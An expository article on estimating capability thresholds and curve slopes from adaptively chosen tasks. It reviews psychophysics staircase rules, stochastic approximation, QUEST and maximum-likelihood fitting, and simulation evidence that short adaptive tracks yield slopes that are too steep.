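# Bias in capability thresholds measured with adaptively chosen tasks

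## Success curves, thresholds and adaptive testing

A capability threshold is the difficulty at which a person or an AI model succeeds at a stated rate, most often half the time. Researchers estimate it by setting tasks of rated difficulty and recording successes and failures. When attempts are expensive, they often use an adaptive test, which sets the difficulty of each task based on earlier results. Such tests find the threshold with few attempts, but in small samples they distort some other estimates, especially of how abruptly success gives way to failure as tasks get harder. Most of the theory comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical stimuli. AI evaluators have recently adopted similar methods. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that its adaptive framework needs 90% fewer test items than a full benchmark.

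Suppose an evaluator can run at most 30 attempts and wants to estimate the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. She has a collection of tasks rated by difficulty. She has to decide which tasks to give the model, and then how to calculate the estimate from the 30 results.

### The success curve

The model's probability of success, taken as a function of difficulty, is its success curve. Psychophysicists call it the psychometric function, and they usually plot it against the intensity of a stimulus, so that their curves rise as the task gets easier. Plotted against difficulty, the same curves fall. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, lists several formulas in common use, among them the logistic curve:

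p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(d − m)))

Here d is the difficulty of the task, m is the threshold and b is the slope. When d equals m, the exponent is zero and the success rate is one half. The slope determines how fast the success rate falls as difficulty increases; at the threshold, it falls at a rate of b/4 per level. Some papers report the reciprocal, 1/b, which is the spread of the curve.

For example, on a scale of five difficulty levels with a threshold at level 3 and a slope of 1, the success rates at levels 1 to 5 are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, rounded to one decimal place.

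Once the evaluator knows m and b she can find the difficulty for any other success rate q:

d(q) = m + (1/b) · ln((1 − q)/q)

For a success rate of 80% on the example curve this gives 3 − 1.39, or level 1.61. Suppose the evaluator has the 50% point exactly right but believes the slope is 2 instead of 1. She will put the 80% threshold at level 2.31, where the model succeeds only two times in three. If each level stands for a doubling in task length, as it might in work on time horizons (which rate tasks by the time a skilled human needs), she has overstated the 80% threshold by a factor of 1.6. An error in the slope therefore matters for any threshold other than the 50% point.

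Real curves seldom run all the way from 1 to 0. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing still succeeds a quarter of the time. This floor is the guess rate, g. At the other end, people blink and models return malformed answers, so some failures occur on trivially easy tasks; their frequency is the lapse rate, l. The usual correction squeezes the logistic curve F between the two limits:

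p(d) = g + (1 − g − l) · F(d)

With a guess rate of 0.25 and no lapses, the midpoint of F corresponds to a success rate of 62.5%. Researchers who use multiple-choice tasks often define the threshold as this midpoint, so readers have to check which success rate a published threshold refers to.

A single lapse can nearly halve the fitted slope of a success curve, as an example in Wichmann and Hill (2000), *The psychometric function I*, shows. An observer had completed five blocks of 50 trials and answered the first 49 trials of a sixth, easy block correctly. The fitted slope was 1.045. If the observer then blinked on the last trial and guessed wrong, the slope fell to 0.560. A curve with a ceiling of 100% makes failure on a very easy task almost impossible, so the fit can accommodate the failure only by becoming shallower everywhere. When Wichmann and Hill also estimated a small lapse rate,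 the slope rose to 1.062.

That remedy needs some trials on easy tasks. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting such curves, a freely fitted lapse rate means little when few or no trials lie near the ceiling. Some adaptive methods place few or no trials there.

### Fixed and adaptive designs

In a fixed design, the evaluator chooses the difficulty levels and the number of trials before seeing any answers. Psychophysicists call this the method of constant stimuli. It is simple and covers a wide range of the curve, so the evaluator can check whether the curve has the assumed shape. However, she does not know beforehand where the threshold lies, and Levitt (1971) noted in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* that experimenters often need a preliminary experiment to find the right range.

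An evaluator learns little about the threshold from trials far from it, because she can predict most of the answers. For a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the information from one trial about the threshold is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate at the level tested. The variance of an observed success rate over n trials is p(1 − p)/n, so answers near the threshold are also the noisiest. They are still the most useful, because the curve is steepest there and a small shift of the threshold changes the success rate most.

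Information about the slope follows a different pattern. It equals p(1 − p) multiplied by the squared distance from the threshold.

| Level | Success rate | Information about the threshold | Information about the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

A trial exactly at the threshold does not help estimate the slope. Levitt reached the same conclusion for the cumulative normal curve, which is similar to the logistic. For that curve, trials placed 1.57 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint give the most precise estimate of the slope. Placing them one standard deviation on either side is a fair compromise that gives both the threshold and slope estimates roughly 70% of their best precision.

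If the evaluator with 30 attempts knows only that the threshold lies somewhere on a scale of 15 levels, she might set two tasks at each level. If the threshold is in the middle, 20 of her attempts will be at levels where the model succeeds more than 95% or less than 5% of the time, and those 20 will supply about 15% of the information. The standard error of her threshold estimate will then be about 0.71 levels. Putting all 30 attempts at the threshold would reduce it to 0.37, but she would have to know the threshold in advance. To get the same standard error by spreading attempts evenly across the levels, she would need about 113 of them.

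An adaptive design uses each answer to choose the difficulty of the next task. In the simplest kind, the staircase, the evaluator sets a task one level harder after a success and one level easier after a failure. Ten trials on the five-level scale might run as follows, with S for success and F for failure.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
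| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Answer | S | S | S | F | F | S | S | F | S | F |

The track climbs from the easiest level until the first failure, at trial 4, and then hovers around the 50% point. Other rules settle at different points. Nine of the ten trials fall on levels 2 to 4. She can estimate the threshold by averaging the levels at which the track changed direction. The first four are 4, 2, 4 and 3, which average 3.25, close to the true value of 3. Levitt recommended continuing for at least six or eight such reversals. He also reported, from earlier sampling studies, that this averaging was more efficient below 30 trials than the maximum likelihood method described below.

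Recent simulations support the advantage of adaptive testing for estimating thresholds. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed design with five adaptive methods, all more elaborate than a staircase, in tests of 60 to 120 trials. The median bias of the threshold was above 3.5% for the fixed design and below 1% for every adaptive method. At 120 trials, the two best adaptive methods were 3.6 times as precise as the fixed design. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fixed design's bias came from the fit, which held the lapse rate at 1.75% while the simulated observers lapsed between 0.5% and 3.5% of the time. Fixing the lapse rate is unlikely to explain the gap in precision, since Wichmann and Hill found that freeing it can make estimates more scattered. The comparison did not cover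 slopes.

The accuracy of threshold estimates depended on success falling steadily as tasks got harder. When Chopin and colleagues simulated observers who did best at a middle difficulty and worse on either side, every method that assumed a steady fall, whether fixed or adaptive, had a median bias above 4,000%.

### Fitting a curve to the answers

Averaging the turning points gives a threshold but no slope. To estimate the slope, or an 80% threshold, the evaluator has to fit a curve, and the standard method is maximum likelihood. For each candidate curve, she calculates the probability of the answers she observed by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers. The maximum likelihood estimate is the threshold and slope that make this product largest.

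In the ten-trial track, the model succeeded in its one trial at level 1, both trials at level 2, three of four at level 3 and none of three at level 4. The true curve's success rates at these levels are 0.881, 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269, so the probability of that sequence is 0.881 × 0.731² × 0.5⁴ × 0.731³, or about 0.0115. A curve with the same threshold and twice the slope has success rates of 0.982, 0.881, 0.5 and 0.119, and it makes the sequence nearly three times as probable, at about 0.033. As the curve gets steeper, the probability keeps rising towards 0.105, the value for a vertical drop at level 3, with certain success below that level and certain failure above it. No finite slope fits best, so fitting software will report a huge slope or an error.

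With only ten trials, this could also happen by chance in a fixed design, so it is not yet evidence that adaptive testing makes slopes too steep. Checking for that bias requires looking at the average estimate over many repetitions of the same test.

### Bias and random error

Suppose two hypothetical methods each estimate the slope of the example curve five times, and the true slope is 1. Method A returns 0.6, 1.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9. Method B returns 1.3, 1.4, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3. Their typical errors (root mean squared error) are nearly the same, 0.32 for A and 0.31 for B. A's estimates average 1.0, so all its error is scatter, whereas B's average 1.3, so nearly all its error is bias, a shift in one direction that every repetition shares.

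If an evaluator averages the slopes of a hundred similar models, method A's errors largely cancel out, but method B's do not. She will also overestimate her accuracy with method B, because its results agree closely from one run to the next. Wichmann and Hill cite a rule of thumb that bias should stay below a quarter of the standard deviation of the estimates. Method B's bias is about four times the standard deviation.

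Bias cannot be measured directly in a real experiment because, as Treutwein pointed out, the experimenter never knows the true threshold. The evidence has to come from simulated test-takers whose curves the researcher has chosen. Simulations also help distinguish biases with different causes. When Wichmann and Hill wrongly fixed the lapse rate at zero, the bias was about as large with 960 trials as with 120, because more data do not correct a wrong formula. Small-sample bias can arise even when the formula is right, but it normally shrinks as trials accumulate. Levitt warned that fixed designs also give highly variable and substantially biased slope estimates in small samples. For some placements of the trials, Wichmann and Hill judged even 120 too few to estimate thresholds and slopes reliably.

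In adaptive testing, the results also determine which tasks come next. In the ten-trial track, the failure at trial 5 was evidence about the success rate at level 3, and it was also the reason trial 6 took place at level 2. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, showed that this double use does not change the likelihood formula. The staircase rule depends only on past levels and answers, so the part of the likelihood that describes the choice of tasks contains neither the threshold nor the slope and can be ignored when estimating them. With enough trials, the estimates therefore approach the true values, as they do in a fixed design.

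With only 30 attempts, an evaluator can't rely much on that guarantee. Kristensen and colleagues simulated staircases and found that the estimated slopes were too steep on average, a pattern psychophysicists already knew, while the 50% point was hardly affected. The evaluator therefore needs to know how, and by how much, her estimates are affected when she analyses the same answers that were used to choose the tasks.

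## Up-and-down rules and where they settle, 1948 to 1998

Researchers on two continents devised the staircase independently in the 1940s, for studies of the senses and for testing explosives. Oron and Flournoy (2024), in *Up-and-Down*, review the designs that followed and report that anaesthetists, toxicologists and materials engineers still use them widely. They define an up-and-down design as one that moves at most one level at a time, where each move depends on the last few answers and nothing is estimated along the way. The evaluator chooses the rule for the threshold she wants, but whether her estimate ends up there also depends on where she starts, how large her steps are and how she averages the results.

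### Rules with fixed steps

Dixon and Mood published the best-known up-and-down rule in 1948. As Treutwein recounts, they were measuring how sensitive explosive mixtures are to shock by dropping a weight on samples from different heights. The staircase in the ten-trial example uses their one-up one-down rule.

A staircase settles around the level where the next task is equally likely to be harder or easier. Oron and Flournoy call this level the balance point. Under the one-up one-down rule, the chance of a harder task is the success rate p and the chance of an easier one is 1 − p, so the balance point is where p is 50%.

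To find a threshold at a higher success rate, the evaluator has to slow the climb towards harder tasks. Levitt's rules of 1971 do this by requiring several successes in a row. Suppose she moves to a harder level only after two consecutive successes, and to an easier one after any failure. At a given level, the track moves harder with probability p². It moves easier if the model fails at once, with probability 1 − p, or succeeds and then fails, with probability p(1 − p). *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a description of a software toolbox for hearing tests, sets out the algebra:

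p² = (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p²

An up-and-down rule settles where it is equally likely to make the next trial harder or easier. If the rule requires two successes in a row before making the task harder, then p² = 1/2, where p is the chance of success on each trial, and p is 70.7%. If it requires three, p³ = 1/2 and p is 79.4%. In general, a rule that requires k successes settles at 0.5^(1/k). Psychophysicists call the two-success rule "one-up two-down" because they raise the intensity of the stimulus after one failure and lower it after two successes. Levitt listed eight rules of this family, but they reach only six different success rates, and 75% is not among them.

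That gap matters for two-option questions, where guessing alone gives 50% and the midpoint of the curve is 75%. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed moving after every answer but with steps of different sizes. If the step is a after a success and b after a failure, the track has no tendency to drift when

p · a = (1 − p) · b, which gives p = b/(a + b)

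A rule that moves one step harder after a success and three steps easier after a failure settles where the success rate is 75%. To settle at 80%, the move after a failure has to be four times as large as the move after a success.

Kaernbach also argued that Levitt's rules waste information. Under the three-success rule, two successes followed by a failure make the next task a full step easier, just as a failure on the first attempt would. If the difficulty instead rises by a third of a step after each success and falls by a full step after each failure, the two successes count, and the same sequence makes the next task only a third of a step easier.

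In simulations of 10,000 tracks per condition, Kaernbach found that weighted steps produced about 5% less error than the two-success rule, or the same error in about 10% less time. They were also less affected by a badly chosen step size. The gain is small, and it excludes much of the time needed to reach the threshold. Kaernbach counted the whole approach as eight trials, reasoning that experimenters usually take larger steps at the start.

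When unequal steps are impractical, the evaluator can leave some moves to chance. In the biased-coin design, she moves easier after every failure, but after a success she moves harder only with a set probability and otherwise repeats the level. For a target of 80% the probability is one quarter, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which equals the failure rate at the target, so moves in the two directions balance. Such targets are easy to get wrong. Kaernbach reports that Tyler and Gorea used a probability of one third in 1986 and believed that their rule settled at 79%, when it settles at 75%.

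An evaluator who runs several attempts at once can use a group design, which sets several tasks at the same level and chooses the next level based on the number of failures. The last row of the table translates one of Oron and Flournoy's examples into these terms.

| Rule | Harder | Easier | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-up one-down | After each success | After each failure | 50% |
| Two successes in a row | After two successes | After any failure | 70.7% |
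| Three successes in a row | After three successes | After any failure | 79.4% |
| Weighted steps | One step after each success | Three steps after each failure | 75% |
| Biased coin | After one success in four, at random | After each failure | 80% |
| Groups of five tasks | After no failures | After three or more failures | 69.8% |

### The staircase as a random walk

The tracks fluctuate around these targets. A fixed-step track never stops moving, because even at the threshold the next answer either moves it away or counts toward moving it away.

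The levels form a random walk, in which chance decides each step but the odds depend on the current level. On the five-level example curve, whose threshold is level 3, the model succeeds 73% of the time at level 2. The next task is therefore one level harder with probability 0.73 and one level easier with probability 0.27, so the track moves up 0.46 levels on average. At level 4 it moves down 0.46 levels on average. The average step towards the threshold grows with distance from it, because success or failure becomes more predictable.

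Kristensen and colleagues give a formula for the probability of each level at each trial. Written in terms of difficulty, with P_t(d) as the probability that trial t takes place at level d, it reads:

P_t(d) = p(d − 1) · P_{t−1}(d − 1) + (1 − p(d + 1)) · P_{t−1}(d + 1)

The rule selects level d only when the model has just succeeded at a task one level easier or failed at a task one level harder. No tasks lie beyond the ends of the scale, so when the rule would go past an end, Kristensen and colleagues repeat the end level.

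After enough steps, the walk reaches a distribution that no longer changes. For the example curve it is:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Long-run share of trials | 7.5% | 24.6% | 35.9% | 24.6% | 7.5% |

For level 3, the formula gives the same result: 0.246 × 0.731 from level 2, plus the same amount from level 4, is 0.359. The average level is exactly 3, so averaging the levels gives the right threshold in the long run.

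An up-and-down rule quickly approaches its long-run distribution of levels. Oron and Flournoy calculated this approach for a rule targeting a 70.7% success rate, starting from the end of the scale. By trial 15 the distribution of the next level was hardly distinguishable from the long-run one, and by about trial 25 the two looked identical. But the distribution of all the levels visited over 30 trials still showed the effect of the starting point. Averaging every level includes the early ones, which accounts for much of the bias in staircase thresholds.

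### Steps that shrink

Robbins and Monro showed in 1951 how to make a track converge on the threshold itself. Their method, stochastic approximation, divides each step by the number of trials so far. If D is the difficulty at trial n, Z is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and q is the success rate sought, the next difficulty is

D + (c/n) · (Z − q)

where c is a constant that the evaluator chooses. A success moves the track harder by c(1 − q)/n and a failure moves it easier by cq/n. These moves are in the same ratio as Kaernbach's weighted steps, so they balance at the same success rate. Because they keep shrinking, the track closes in on the threshold, whatever the shape of the success curve, as long as success falls steadily with difficulty. The last level tested can then serve as the estimate.

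The long-run variance of this estimate is q(1 − q) divided by both n and the square of the curve's slope at the target. For the example curve and a 50% target, 30 trials give a standard error of 0.37 levels, the same as if all 30 had been placed at the threshold. Treutwein reports that Taylor adopted this variance in 1971 as a standard for judging other adaptive methods.

The method recovers slowly from a bad starting level. With c = 4 and a 50% target, the steps are 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and so on. A track that began eight levels too easy would need 31 trials to reach the threshold, even if the model succeeded every time. In 1958 Kesten published a version that, after the second trial, shrinks the step only when the answers switch between success and failure. With the same run of successes, it covers the eight levels in seven trials.

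Treutwein complained in 1995 that psychophysicists had ignored stochastic approximation for more than 40 years. *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* later found in simulations that Kesten's version converged accurately however steep the success curve was, provided the track began with a clearly easy task and a large step. It also performed better than staircases with fixed steps. But stochastic approximation requires a finely graded difficulty scale, because late in a track its steps shrink to a small fraction of a level.

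### Refitting after every trial

The methods described so far use only the latest answer or the last few to set the next difficulty. Pentland's best PEST, from 1980, uses all the answers so far. After each trial it computes the maximum likelihood estimate of the threshold and sets the next task at that difficulty. The experimenter fixes the slope of the curve beforehand so that only its position has to be estimated, which is possible with few answers.

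With a logistic curve and a fixed slope, the maximum likelihood estimate of the threshold is the value at which the expected number of successes on the tasks set so far equals the number observed. Suppose the model succeeds on a first task at level 3 of the five-level scale. The expected number of successes is below one at every finite threshold, so the estimate is infinite and the second task is the hardest available, at level 5. If the model fails there, the estimate drops to level 4, where the two predicted success rates add up to one. If it then succeeds at level 4, the estimate rises to 4.8 with an assumed slope of 1, or to 4.55 with an assumed slope of 2.

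Watson and Pelli's QUEST, published in 1983, uses prior information to restrain the first jumps. The experimenter guesses the threshold and states how uncertain the guess is. QUEST combines this bell-shaped prior distribution with the answers and sets the next task at the most probable threshold, but it leaves the prior out of the final estimate. King-Smith and colleagues later compared variants of QUEST by working through every possible sequence of answers, which removes simulation noise. According to Treutwein, they found that the mean of the distribution gave less biased and more reliable thresholds than its peak. Treutwein recommended a method of this kind to anyone who needed only the threshold, with about 20 trials for yes-or-no tasks and about 50 for two-option questions.

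Oron and Flournoy prefer up-and-down rules for small samples, and the main evidence comes from early-stage cancer trials. These trials seek the highest tolerable dose, so a harmful reaction counts as a failure. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, simulated designs that refit a curve or a rate after each group of patients. The refitting designs found the right dose about as often as up-and-down designs did, but the number of groups treated at that dose varied far more between simulated trials. It could also change when the same patients entered in a different order. A refitting design tends to settle early on one dose, so the first patients have a disproportionate influence.

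Oron and Hoff describe a real trial that used a single-parameter model with 15 dose levels. After 16 patients without a harmful reaction, the researchers raised the dose from level 4 to level 7. The next two patients both had reactions, yet the refitted model recommended raising it again, to level 9. An up-and-down rule would have lowered the dose. The researchers stopped the trial and replaced the model.

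Assuming the wrong slope biases a 50% threshold less than one might expect. Suppose an evaluator sets 20 tasks exactly at the threshold and 10 tasks two levels easier, the true slope is 1, and the model succeeds exactly as often as the true curve predicts. Her threshold estimate will be 0.10 levels too easy if she assumes a slope of 2, and 0.44 levels too hard if she assumes a slope of 0.5. If she had placed the tasks symmetrically around the threshold, neither assumption would have caused an error. Similarly, moderate mismatches had little effect on threshold estimates in simulations by Madigan and Williams (1987), which Treutwein cites.

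The assumed slope causes more trouble when the stopping rule also depends on it. A steep assumed curve makes the estimate look more certain than it is, so a test that runs until it reaches a set precision will end too soon. Treutwein advised assuming a slope shallower than the expected one, which makes tests slightly longer. Steep assumed curves also make estimates more vulnerable to lapses. In a 1992 study by Swanson and Birch, high lapse rates caused what Treutwein calls unacceptable bias in maximum likelihood methods, because the assumed curve made no allowance for lapses.

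### Bias from the starting level

Suppose a one-up one-down track starts eight steps easier than the model's threshold. The model succeeds on the first eight trials, as the distance to the threshold shrinks from 8 steps to 1. Over the next twelve trials, the levels average out to the threshold. The first eight distances add up to 36 steps, so the mean of all 20 levels is 36/20, or 1.8 steps too easy. On the example curve, with steps of one level, the model succeeds about 86% of the time at that difficulty, yet the evaluator would report it as the 50% threshold.

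This error shrinks with more trials, but after 100 trials it would still be 0.36 steps. Discarding the first eight trials removes it, but the estimate then depends on 12 levels instead of 20, which raises its standard error by about 29%. In practice the evaluator cannot tell exactly where the climb ended. If she discards only four trials, the remaining 16 are still 0.63 steps too easy on average.

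Averaging the reversals, the points where the track changes direction, avoids most of this, since an unbroken climb contains none. But a single accidental failure during the climb can still bias the estimate. Suppose the model fails by accident on the fifth task, four steps below its threshold, and the track then resumes its climb. The failure creates two false reversals, four and five steps too easy. If the evaluator averages eight reversals and the other six are right on average, her estimate is 1.1 steps too easy. Kaernbach discarded the first two reversals of every track, which would remove exactly this error. The remaining systematic errors were still generally towards the starting level.

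Rules that require several successes in a row take more trials to recover from a start far from where they settle. Under the two-success rule, climbing eight steps takes 16 trials, more than half of a 30-trial run. A remedy from the 1960s, which Oron and Flournoy strongly recommend, is to begin with one-up one-down and switch to the intended rule once the track contains at least one success and one failure.

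### Step size and guessing

Larger steps also bring the track to the threshold sooner, but it then varies more widely around it. In Kaernbach's simulations, short tracks with steps below the best size ended before reaching the threshold, while larger steps did well in short tracks and badly in long ones. The best average step was about one sixth of the distance between the 60% and 90% points of the success curve. On a curve with a slope of 1, that is just under half a level. Dixon and Mood had recommended much larger steps, between 0.5 and 2.4 standard deviations of a cumulative normal curve, or roughly 0.9 to 4 levels on the same scale. Following either recommendation requires some idea of the slope before the test begins.

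Guessing is one likely reason for the difference, since Kaernbach simulated two-option questions and Dixon and Mood's explosives tests involved no guessing. A correct guess on a task that is too hard leads to an even harder task instead of an easier one. On two-option questions, the success rate never falls below 50%, so a one-up one-down track has no level to settle at and drifts to the hard end of the scale.

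Four-option questions have a 50% point, but the track spends too much time at harder levels. With a slope of 1 and steps of one level, the random-walk formula gives an average level 0.31 levels above that point, where the model succeeds only 45% of the time. The evaluator could not detect this from the overall success rate, which is still 50% because the rule forces successes and failures to balance over the whole track.

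García-Pérez examined such staircases in *Forced-choice staircases with fixed step sizes* (1998), for both very long and short tracks, and found that they settle away from Levitt's nominal targets. Levitt's target is the level where a move up and a move down are equally likely, but the average of the levels visited matches it only if the track strays equally far on both sides. For two-option questions and the two-success rule, with a slope of 1, the same random-walk calculation puts the average reversal at a success rate of 67.7% with steps of one level and 64.6% with steps of two, instead of the nominal 70.7%.

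Unlike starting-point bias, this offset persists however long the track runs. It depends on the size of the steps relative to the spread of the curve, so two models with the same threshold but different slopes can get different estimates from the same staircase. Smaller steps reduce the offset, but the track then takes longer to reach the threshold. Many experimenters therefore start with large steps and reduce them once the track is near the threshold.

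### The end of the scale

A threshold near the hardest available task produces another lasting error. Suppose the example model's threshold is at level 5, the top of the scale, so the model succeeds on half of the tasks at that level. A one-up one-down track can fall below level 5, but it can't rise above it to compensate. Its long-run average is level 4.38, where the model succeeds 65% of the time. If the threshold lies beyond the scale, the average still falls within it and looks like an ordinary result.

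Oron and Flournoy call this problem boundary bias and regard some of the biases of averaging methods as difficult or impossible to correct. The available confidence intervals do not reliably reveal the problem either. Even the interval for averaged levels in Oron and Flournoy's software generally contains the true threshold at least five percentage points less often than it should.

They recommend estimating the threshold from the success rates instead of averaging levels. Their method, centred isotonic regression, assumes only that success does not become more likely as tasks get harder. The evaluator calculates the success rate at each level tested. If the rate at a harder level equals or exceeds the rate at an easier one, she merges the two into a single point. She then joins the points with straight lines and reads off the difficulty where the line crosses the target rate.

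In the ten-trial track, the line between 75% at level 3 and 0% at level 4 crosses 50% at level 3.33. Isotonic regression needs no slope, so it works even on these answers, for which maximum likelihood found no finite slope. In principle it can also find a threshold at the hardest level, because it uses the success rate there rather than the average position of the track. It cannot locate a threshold beyond the levels tested.

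Success rates from an adaptive test are biased because the model's answers also determine how many tasks it receives at each level. Oron and Flournoy report that this bias is close to zero near the target but grows on either side of it, where the observed rates are more extreme than the true ones. They partly correct for it by adding one imaginary trial at each level, scored at the target rate. In the ten-trial track, this changes the rate at level 3 from 3/4 to 3.5/5 and the rate at level 4 from 0/3 to 0.5/4. The estimated threshold moves only from 3.33 to 3.35, but the line between the two rates becomes about a quarter less steep. Even with this correction, Oron and Flournoy generally advise against using a track aimed at one success rate to estimate the threshold for another.

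## Simulations find slopes too steep, 1981 to 1999

With a fitted slope, an evaluator can convert a 50% threshold into an 80% threshold without running a second track. *Converting between measures of slope of the psychometric function* (Strasburger, 2001) adds that the slope indicates how reliable a threshold estimate is and allows comparisons between studies that defined the threshold at different success rates. *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures* (Leek, Hanna and Marshall, 1992) notes that a threshold at one success rate may describe a new phenomenon poorly. By 1992, some experimenters were already fitting whole success curves to staircase answers, although nobody had shown that the resulting slopes were reliable.

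In *Hybrid adaptive procedure for estimation of psychometric functions* (1981), Hall fitted curves to adaptive data mainly to get better thresholds. He chose the difficulty levels with PEST, a 1967 method that runs a block of trials at one level before moving to another, then estimated the threshold from a curve fitted to all the trials. The fit also produced a slope, which he checked in simulations of four-choice questions. According to Leek and colleagues, his slope estimates were biased and only moderately reliable.

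### A thousand tracks per condition

Leek and colleagues, who worked at United States Army and Navy laboratories, simulated listeners picking out a faint sound from two, three or four alternatives. A quieter sound makes the task harder. Their success curve is based on d′, a measure of how well the listener can detect the sound:

d′ = m · E^k

Here E is the energy of the sound, m is the listener's sensitivity and k is the slope. If d′ is zero, the listener is guessing. Doubling the energy doubles d′ if the slope is 1 and quadruples it if the slope is 2. These slopes are on a different scale from those of the logistic curve. On two-choice questions, a d′ of 1 gives a success rate of 76%. Making the sound 2 decibels (dB) quieter lowers that rate to 71% if the slope is 0.5, 67% if it is 1 and 61% if it is 2.

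Leek and colleagues simulated 1,000 tracks for each combination of number of choices, target, true slope and track length. The targets were 71% (the two-success rule) and 79% (the three-success rule). The true slopes were 0.5, 1 and 2, and the tracks had 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 600 trials. Each track started 15 to 20 dB easier than the threshold and moved in 5 dB steps until it had reversed twice, then in 2 dB steps. Leek and colleagues discarded the trials with 5 dB steps and did not count them in the track length.

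They fitted the slopes by maximum likelihood, using the same formula that had generated the answers, so a wrong formula can't explain the errors they found. A long climb from a bad starting level can't explain them either.

In every condition, slopes from tracks of 50 to 200 trials were too steep on average. The table shows the average measured slope when the true slope was 1 and the target was 71%. These averages were calculated by inverting the correction formula that Leek and colleagues published.

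| Trials | Two choices | Three choices | Four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 200 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Beyond 200 trials, the estimates were close to the true slope, and longer tracks improved them little. Changing the target made almost no difference. With two choices and 50 trials, the average was also 1.45 at the 79% target.

Two-choice questions gave the worst slope estimates, probably because more of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Three-choice tests needed about two thirds as many trials for the same precision. However, if the listener hears the alternatives one after another, each three-choice trial has three sounds instead of two, which offsets most of the reduction.

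The fitting method also affected the slopes. In a 1988 version of the study, Leek and colleagues used probit analysis, an older technique that rescales success rates from 50%–100% to 0%–100%. For two-choice questions at the 71% target, it gave strongly biased slopes, and longer tracks hardly reduced the bias. Maximum likelihood removed most of that disadvantage, but slopes from short tracks were still too steep.

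Threshold estimates were much more accurate than slope estimates. At the 71% target, the fitted threshold was within 1 dB of the true one in every condition, even with 50 trials. Averaging the reversals was less accurate than fitting on two-choice questions, giving estimates 2 to 3 dB too hard even in the longest tracks. García-Pérez later examined this kind of lasting offset. At the 79% target, the fitted threshold missed by more than 1 dB only for the shallowest curve, in tracks of 50 or 100 trials with three or four choices. Leek and colleagues considered 50 trials adequate for a threshold but recommended at least 100 for a slope.

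### Infinite slopes

Like the earlier ten-trial example, some of the short tracks had no finite slope estimate. In a multiple-choice test, this happens when accuracy is at chance at one level and perfect at the next easier level.

Suppose a two-choice track has two successes in four trials at one level and five successes in five trials at the next easier level. The best-fitting curve drops vertically between the two levels, because no curve with a finite slope predicts exactly 50% at the harder level and 100% at the easier one.

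This happens more often with few trials at each level. If the true success rate at the easier level is 85%, the probability of five successes in five trials is 44%, but that of twenty in twenty is 4%.

In these cases the fitting program returned the steepest slope it allowed, and doubling that limit did not produce more usable estimates. Leek and colleagues discarded these tracks and simulated replacements until they had 1,000 finite slopes for each condition. They reasoned that an experimenter with such a result would collect more data. When they compared the efficiency of different tests, they included the trials from the discarded tracks. For example, if they had to replace 50 tracks to get 1,000 finite slopes, they counted each 50-trial track as 52.5 trials.

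The discarded tracks had the steepest fits, so the published figures understate the bias for an experimenter who keeps every result. Leek and colleagues concluded from O'Regan and Humbert's 1989 study of small samples that infinite slopes also occur without an adaptive rule. The 1,000 finite slopes in each condition were also too steep on average, which is stronger evidence of bias than the infinite slopes.

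### Correcting a measured slope

Leek and colleagues proposed correcting slopes from short tracks with the formula

true slope = a · (measured slope)^b

They published values of a and b for each number of choices, target and track length up to 200 trials. For 50 trials, two choices and a 71% target, a is 0.57 and b is 1.52. The correction therefore reduces a measured slope of 1 to 0.57 × 1^1.52, or 0.57. On this curve, the distance in decibels between any two thresholds is inversely proportional to the slope, so the correction puts the 71% and 90% thresholds 1.75 times as far apart.

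For tracks of 100 or 200 trials, b is close to 1, so the experimenter can correct the measured slope by multiplying it by a. On two-choice questions at the same target, a is 0.76 for 100 trials and 0.88 for 200.

At 50 trials the exponent matters because short tracks compress the differences between slopes. In the two-choice, 71% condition, true slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2 give average measured slopes of about 0.92, 1.45 and 2.28. The estimate is 83% too high for the shallowest curve but only 14% too high for the steepest, so a fourfold difference in true slope becomes a 2.5-fold difference in the estimates.

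Leek and colleagues explored this compression with further 50-trial simulations, using true slopes from 0.5 to 3. As the true slope increased, the measured slope rose more and more slowly towards a ceiling. On a curve with a slope of 3, one 2-dB step can take the success rate from 92% to 64%. Success is almost certain at the next easier level and falls to 54% at the next harder one. The track therefore has hardly any levels that show how the success rate falls, so a wide range of steep curves produces similar measured slopes. Discarding the infinite slopes probably lowers the ceiling further.

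The ceiling also reduces the scatter of the estimates, so they look more reliable than they are. Two listeners with similar, very steep measured slopes may have quite different true slopes. Leek and colleagues advised experimenters to doubt very steep slopes from short tracks and did not expect their correction to work for true slopes above about 2.5.

They suggested using smaller steps for steep curves. A curve with a slope of 2, tested in 1-dB steps, behaves like a curve with a slope of 1 tested in 2-dB steps. Smaller steps therefore make steep curves easier to tell apart, but they also increase the average bias. For a true slope of 2 in the 50-trial, two-choice, 71% condition, the overestimate would rise from 14% to 45%.

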